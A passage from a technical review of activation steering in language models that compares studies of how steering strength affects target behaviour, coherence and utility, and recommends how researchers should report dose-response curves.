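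Xu and colleagues applied these measures to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using questions about psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. Preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then bent and levelled off, whether they used fine-tuned weights, LoRA or steering vectors. Utility was highest near $\alpha = 0$, fell in both directions and then also levelled off.

Their explanation is that the activations of ordinary text lie near a small region of the space of possible activations, which they call the activation manifold. Training prepared the later layers for that region only, so the further steering pushes an activation away from it, the less reliably those layers process it. They describe this loss of reliability by a factor

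$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

which is 1 at the strength $\alpha_0$ where the steered activation is on the manifold, and falls towards zero on either side. $L$ sets how far one can go before the decline becomes noticeable, and $p$ how steep it is. The two curves are then

$$\text{preference} = (s\alpha + k)\,D(\alpha) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = u\,D(\alpha) + c$$

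with constants $s$, $k$, $b$, $u$ and $c$ that they fit to the data. Preference has a term that grows with $\alpha$ because the vector points along the preference. Utility has none, because they assume that the vector is unrelated to competence, so only the damage is left.

These formulas fit very well. Across methods, models and tasks, they accounted for between 83 and 99 per cent of the variance in preference, usually more than 95, and for at least 96 per cent of the variance in utility. But the constants in $D$ may differ between positive and negative strengths, which gives the preference curve nine adjustable numbers. The exponent $p$ alone can produce quite different shapes, as the values of $\alpha D(\alpha)$ for $\alpha_0 = 0$ and $L = 4$ show:

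| | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| $p = 1/2$ | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.94 |

With $p = 1$ the preference rises and then falls, and with $p = 1/2$ it levels off. The formula is flexible enough to fit most smooth curves, and it includes the distance from the manifold only through fitted constants. The fits therefore summarise the data well but are weak evidence for the manifold. The rescaling of activations that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse also flattens both curves, without any assumption about where ordinary activations lie.

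Separating preference from utility is still useful for training. Xu and colleagues built SPLIT, a method whose loss keeps both answers probable and rewards a preference for the target only until that preference reaches a set margin. On AxBench, SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on both models, compared with 1.56 and 1.64 for vectors trained with RePS.

### The inverted U in a sweep of 50 behaviours

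When a judge rates whole answers, strong steering often makes the target behaviour itself decline. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, personas such as pirates and vegans, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They used difference-in-means vectors at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated each answer for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

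On average, the trait rating rose at low strengths, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. A few traits, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering.

The inverted U is compatible with the S-curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found, because their judge accepted any related word. It would count "evil evil evil" as fully evil, whereas a judge with a detailed rubric for a trait would have little to rate in such text. Incoherence is not always why stronger steering fails to increase the effect, though. In *VIAS* (2026), which steers models towards an organisation's values, compliance did not rise steadily with the length of the added vector, even where coherence stayed above the required level. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, people's attachment peaked at half the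 maximum strength while the text remained coherent.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling the model what to be in a prompt. Steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and misaligned behaviours (71.3 against 69.4), but far lower for personas (67.1 against 88.7) and public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply facts about Marie Curie's life. The ranking of categories under steering is uncertain, because personas reached higher peaks than personality traits when they varied the strength. Mean relevance was 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting, but the steering average covers all trials and may include strengths that nobody would use in practice.

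Bas and Novak tested whether the distance between the average activations on positive and negative examples could predict which behaviours a vector can steer, which would save a lot of testing. They found no relationship between this distance and the trait ratings (a correlation of −0.045, $p = 0.76$). The distance is also the length of the steering vector, and at a given $\alpha$, a longer vector changes the activations more. This may raise the trait rating for one behaviour but degrade the text for another.

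The same problem affects their finding that more data allows stronger steering. For the vegan persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while with more examples the trait rating kept rising as the strength increased. But the vectors also became shorter with more examples, so a higher $\alpha$ may have produced a push of the same size as a lower $\alpha$ on a longer vector.

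### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues had found that an average curve can rise with steering strength while many individual prompts move in the opposite direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause using 36 datasets of the same kind. Their questions have two possible answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, Braun built a vector from 250 questions, added it to Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and recorded the change in the log-odds on 500 other questions. To rank the datasets, Braun measured the average log-odds at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and took the slope of the best-fitting line.

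Steering lowered the log-odds of the intended answer on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3 per cent on the best dataset to 50 per cent on the worst. Better instructions or examples in the prompts that produced the vectors did not help. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt, and the resulting vectors pointed in different directions (cosines from 0.07 to 0.86) but worked about equally well.

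Two properties of the training activations did predict success. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the difference for a single question and the final vector. The other is the discriminability index, which divides the gap between positive and negative examples by their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along the vector, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. If the averages are 4 apart and the spread is also 4, $d'$ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. If the averages are 2 apart and the spread is 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. Ranking these two cases by Bas and Novak's distance would put them in the opposite order, which could explain why that distance predicted nothing. The studies also measured different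 outcomes, since Braun scored fixed answers and Bas and Novak rated generated text.

Vector length may explain part of the link with effect size. When the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average and leave a short vector. In the least steerable datasets, a typical individual difference was more than four times as long as the vector, compared with about twice as long in the most steerable ones. Since Braun used the raw vectors at the same $\alpha$, steering was weaker in the least steerable datasets. But this can't explain why more questions moved the wrong way, because weaker steering makes each change smaller without reversing it, as long as the response is roughly linear.

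### Choosing a layer and a strength with fewer trials

Testing every combination of layer and strength takes a lot of work, especially if a judge has to read the answers. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used $d'$ to choose which layers to test. Computing $d'$ requires only the activations used to build the vector, and because $d'$ is a ratio, it doesn't grow merely because activations have larger norms in later layers.

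Hundia and colleagues' full search covers 22 layers and five strengths (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10), or 110 runs for each behaviour. Testing only the layer with the highest $d'$ takes 5 runs, and testing the best three takes 15. They compared these shortcuts with the full search for five behaviours on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the median share of the full search's improvement that each shortcut kept.

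| Test and source of the vector | Best layer by $d'$ | Best three layers by $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over all response tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The medians don't show some failures. For example, with vectors from the last prompt token, the three-layer search for hallucination on Llama 3.1 8B reached a score of 0.60, while the full search reached 0.97. The test sets were small, with 50 questions or 32 prompts per behaviour. Using $d'$ replaces only the search over layers, so researchers still have to try all five strengths.

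For free text, Hundia and colleagues kept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 answers were reasonably fluent. Without this filter, the search could have selected settings that produce broken text, because a judge may score nonsense as hallucination. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly recommend finding the largest strength at which the output has not yet degenerated, then searching below it for the strength at which the output most expresses the concept without losing more than a fixed amount of quality.

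Hundia and colleagues also tested whether an answer's position along the vector shows if steering worked for that answer. On two-option questions, it did so almost perfectly for the three behaviours with a high $d'$ and hardly at all for the other two. The results for free text were inconsistent.

Steering strength has to be chosen separately for each layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the same coefficients worked at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model but destroyed coherence at layer 24. The steering vector was scaled in proportion to the activations, and both were about 2.5 times as large at layer 24. If nothing else about the steering changed, the same relative strength can be harmless at one layer and make the output incoherent two layers later.

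### Angle and size

A single number $\alpha$ controls two changes at once, because adding a vector both turns an activation and changes its length. With the activation $h = (2, 4, 4)$ and the vector $v = (2, -1, 2)$ from the first worked example, the changes are:

| $\alpha$ | Steered activation | Length | Angle to $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 5, 2) | 5.4 | 94° |
| 0 | (2, 4, 4) | 6.0 | 64° |
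| 1 | (4, 3, 6) | 7.8 | 43° |
| 2 | (6, 2, 8) | 10.2 | 32° |
| 4 | (10, 0, 12) | 15.6 | 20° |

The first unit of $\alpha$ turns the activation by 20 degrees, the second by about 12, and the next two by only another 12 combined, while the activation keeps getting longer. If later layers respond mainly to the activation's direction, the effect must level off, even if the model still works normally.

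*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) examines the two changes separately in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Simple classifiers recognised concepts such as sentiment and toxicity equally well whether or not the activations had been rescaled to the same length, and length alone gave them almost no information. Concepts therefore seem to be encoded in an activation's direction, which suggests steering by rotating the activation towards the vector without changing its length, as several recent methods do.

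Rotation gave better results on the concept tests when the turn was small, but with larger turns it damaged the text much more than adding a vector that produced the same final direction. For the largest turn in the study, the text was most natural when the activation was also lengthened by 20 per cent. Adding a vector and then shrinking the result to the activation's original length, as Sauter and Schirmer did in their moral dilemmas, also made the text worse.

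The study's explanation is that a longer activation can represent both the concept and the rest of the context. There may be a simpler explanation. Later layers rescale their input, so their updates don't grow with the activation's length and therefore change the direction of a longer activation less. The experiments steered at one fixed depth and don't show which explanation is right or give a rule for choosing the length. They show that two methods with the same effect on the angle can differ greatly in fluency, so a comparison between methods should report both the effect on the angle and the fluency.

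### How many tokens to steer

Most experimenters add the vector at every token the model generates, so they add it more times in longer answers. If the vector lengthens answers, raising $\alpha$ increases both the size of each addition and the number of additions. A curve measured on short answers is therefore not comparable to one measured on long answers, even at the same strength.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested whether all these pushes are necessary. Their method, Prefix Steering, starts steering at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or five tokens. They tried it on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing a sentiment, being polite, and writing the final answer to a math problem in a box or as plain text.

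On OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix kept most of full steering's effect on refusals and preserved more of the model's score on a difficult knowledge test. Extending the prefix made the model only slightly safer and lowered its accuracy further. Steering short prefixes also kept much of the effect in the other models and tasks, though full steering was stronger in several settings. The comparison is reasonably fair because, for the refusal test, Zhu and Zhu chose a separate strength for each duration, requiring the model to keep at least 80 per cent of its unsteered knowledge score.

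Refusals are the easiest case to understand because once steering has made the model write "Sorry", the rest follows from the text. The mathematics tasks are more surprising because the format of the final answer appears only after a long stretch of unsteered reasoning. Either the reasoning text carries the effect forward, or later tokens still attend to the altered activation at the end of the prompt. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

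They do show mathematically that the second is possible. Changing a token's activation alters both how much later tokens attend to it and what information they get from it. Under mild conditions, some change to an existing token's activation gives one attention head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt would. The proof covers a single head in a single layer and keeps all other activations fixed, so it doesn't show that steering can replace a prompt in a whole model.

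The same analysis gives an exchange rate between duration and strength. To replace steering at several positions with strength $\alpha$ by steering at one position $j$, the single push needs a strength of about

$$\alpha_j = \alpha\, \frac{\sum_i a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that position $i$ receives and the sum runs over all the steered positions. If ten positions receive equal attention, one push at $\alpha = 1$ replaces ten at 0.1. When Zhu and Zhu compared one token with 128, the strength from this formula gave the closest match in attention outputs among those they tried. But the closest match isn't necessarily the best choice, as it may also reproduce the damage that full steering does.

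Intervening on a single token is not enough to change every behaviour. In Xu and Sun's experiments, replacing the last prompt token's activations changed the first word of an answer but not its ethical reasoning. Applying an ethical theory requires new decisions in every sentence, unlike refusing or choosing a format, which the model decides once.

### Reporting a dose-response curve

Given these results, the example below shows what a reader needs to interpret a curve. It uses invented numbers for one vector. Relative strength is Raj's $\eta$, the size of the push compared with the size of the activations.

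| $\alpha$ | Relative strength | Change in log-odds | Range for ten random vectors | Prompts moving the wrong way | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.4 | −1.3 | −0.3 to 0.2 | 29% | 94% |
| −1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 27% | 98% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 99% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 21% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 22% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −1.1 to 1.2 | 37% | 45% |

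Measuring steering strength relative to the activation makes the curve comparable with others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures strength this way and uses a single grid from 0 to 1 for all its models and layers. The number of steered tokens should be reported with the relative strength, because the size of the intervention depends on both.

Testing both signs of $\alpha$ shows whether the vector controls the behaviour in both directions. A vector that raises a rating at both $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = -2$ is probably disturbing the model rather than steering it. In the example, negative steering works but is weaker. When results are percentages, such a gap may only reflect how far the unsteered model could move in each direction, as in the dictator games.

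The effect of random vectors also grows with steering strength, so they have to be run at every strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) does this for vectors meant to reduce sycophancy, plotting each curve against the average of ten random vectors and leaving out conditions in which the output had degraded. On Gemma, vectors for critical personas were distinguishable from the random ones by $\alpha = 1000$ and worked best at 2000. On Qwen, the output had already degraded in some conditions at 500. In the invented example, the real vector's effect at $\alpha = 4$ is barely larger than that of the strongest random vector.

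Researchers should report coherence and the share of failed answers at the same steering strengths as the behaviour. When Herbster and colleagues raised the strength of a fixed vector on Qwen3.6 27B, coherence ratings fell and the steered text became less probable under the unsteered model.

The average change in log-odds should be reported with a measure of spread across prompts. At $\alpha = 1$ in the example, the log-odds rise by 1.2 on average but fall for about one prompt in five. An error bar around the average would not show this, because with enough prompts it becomes very narrow however much the effect varies between them.
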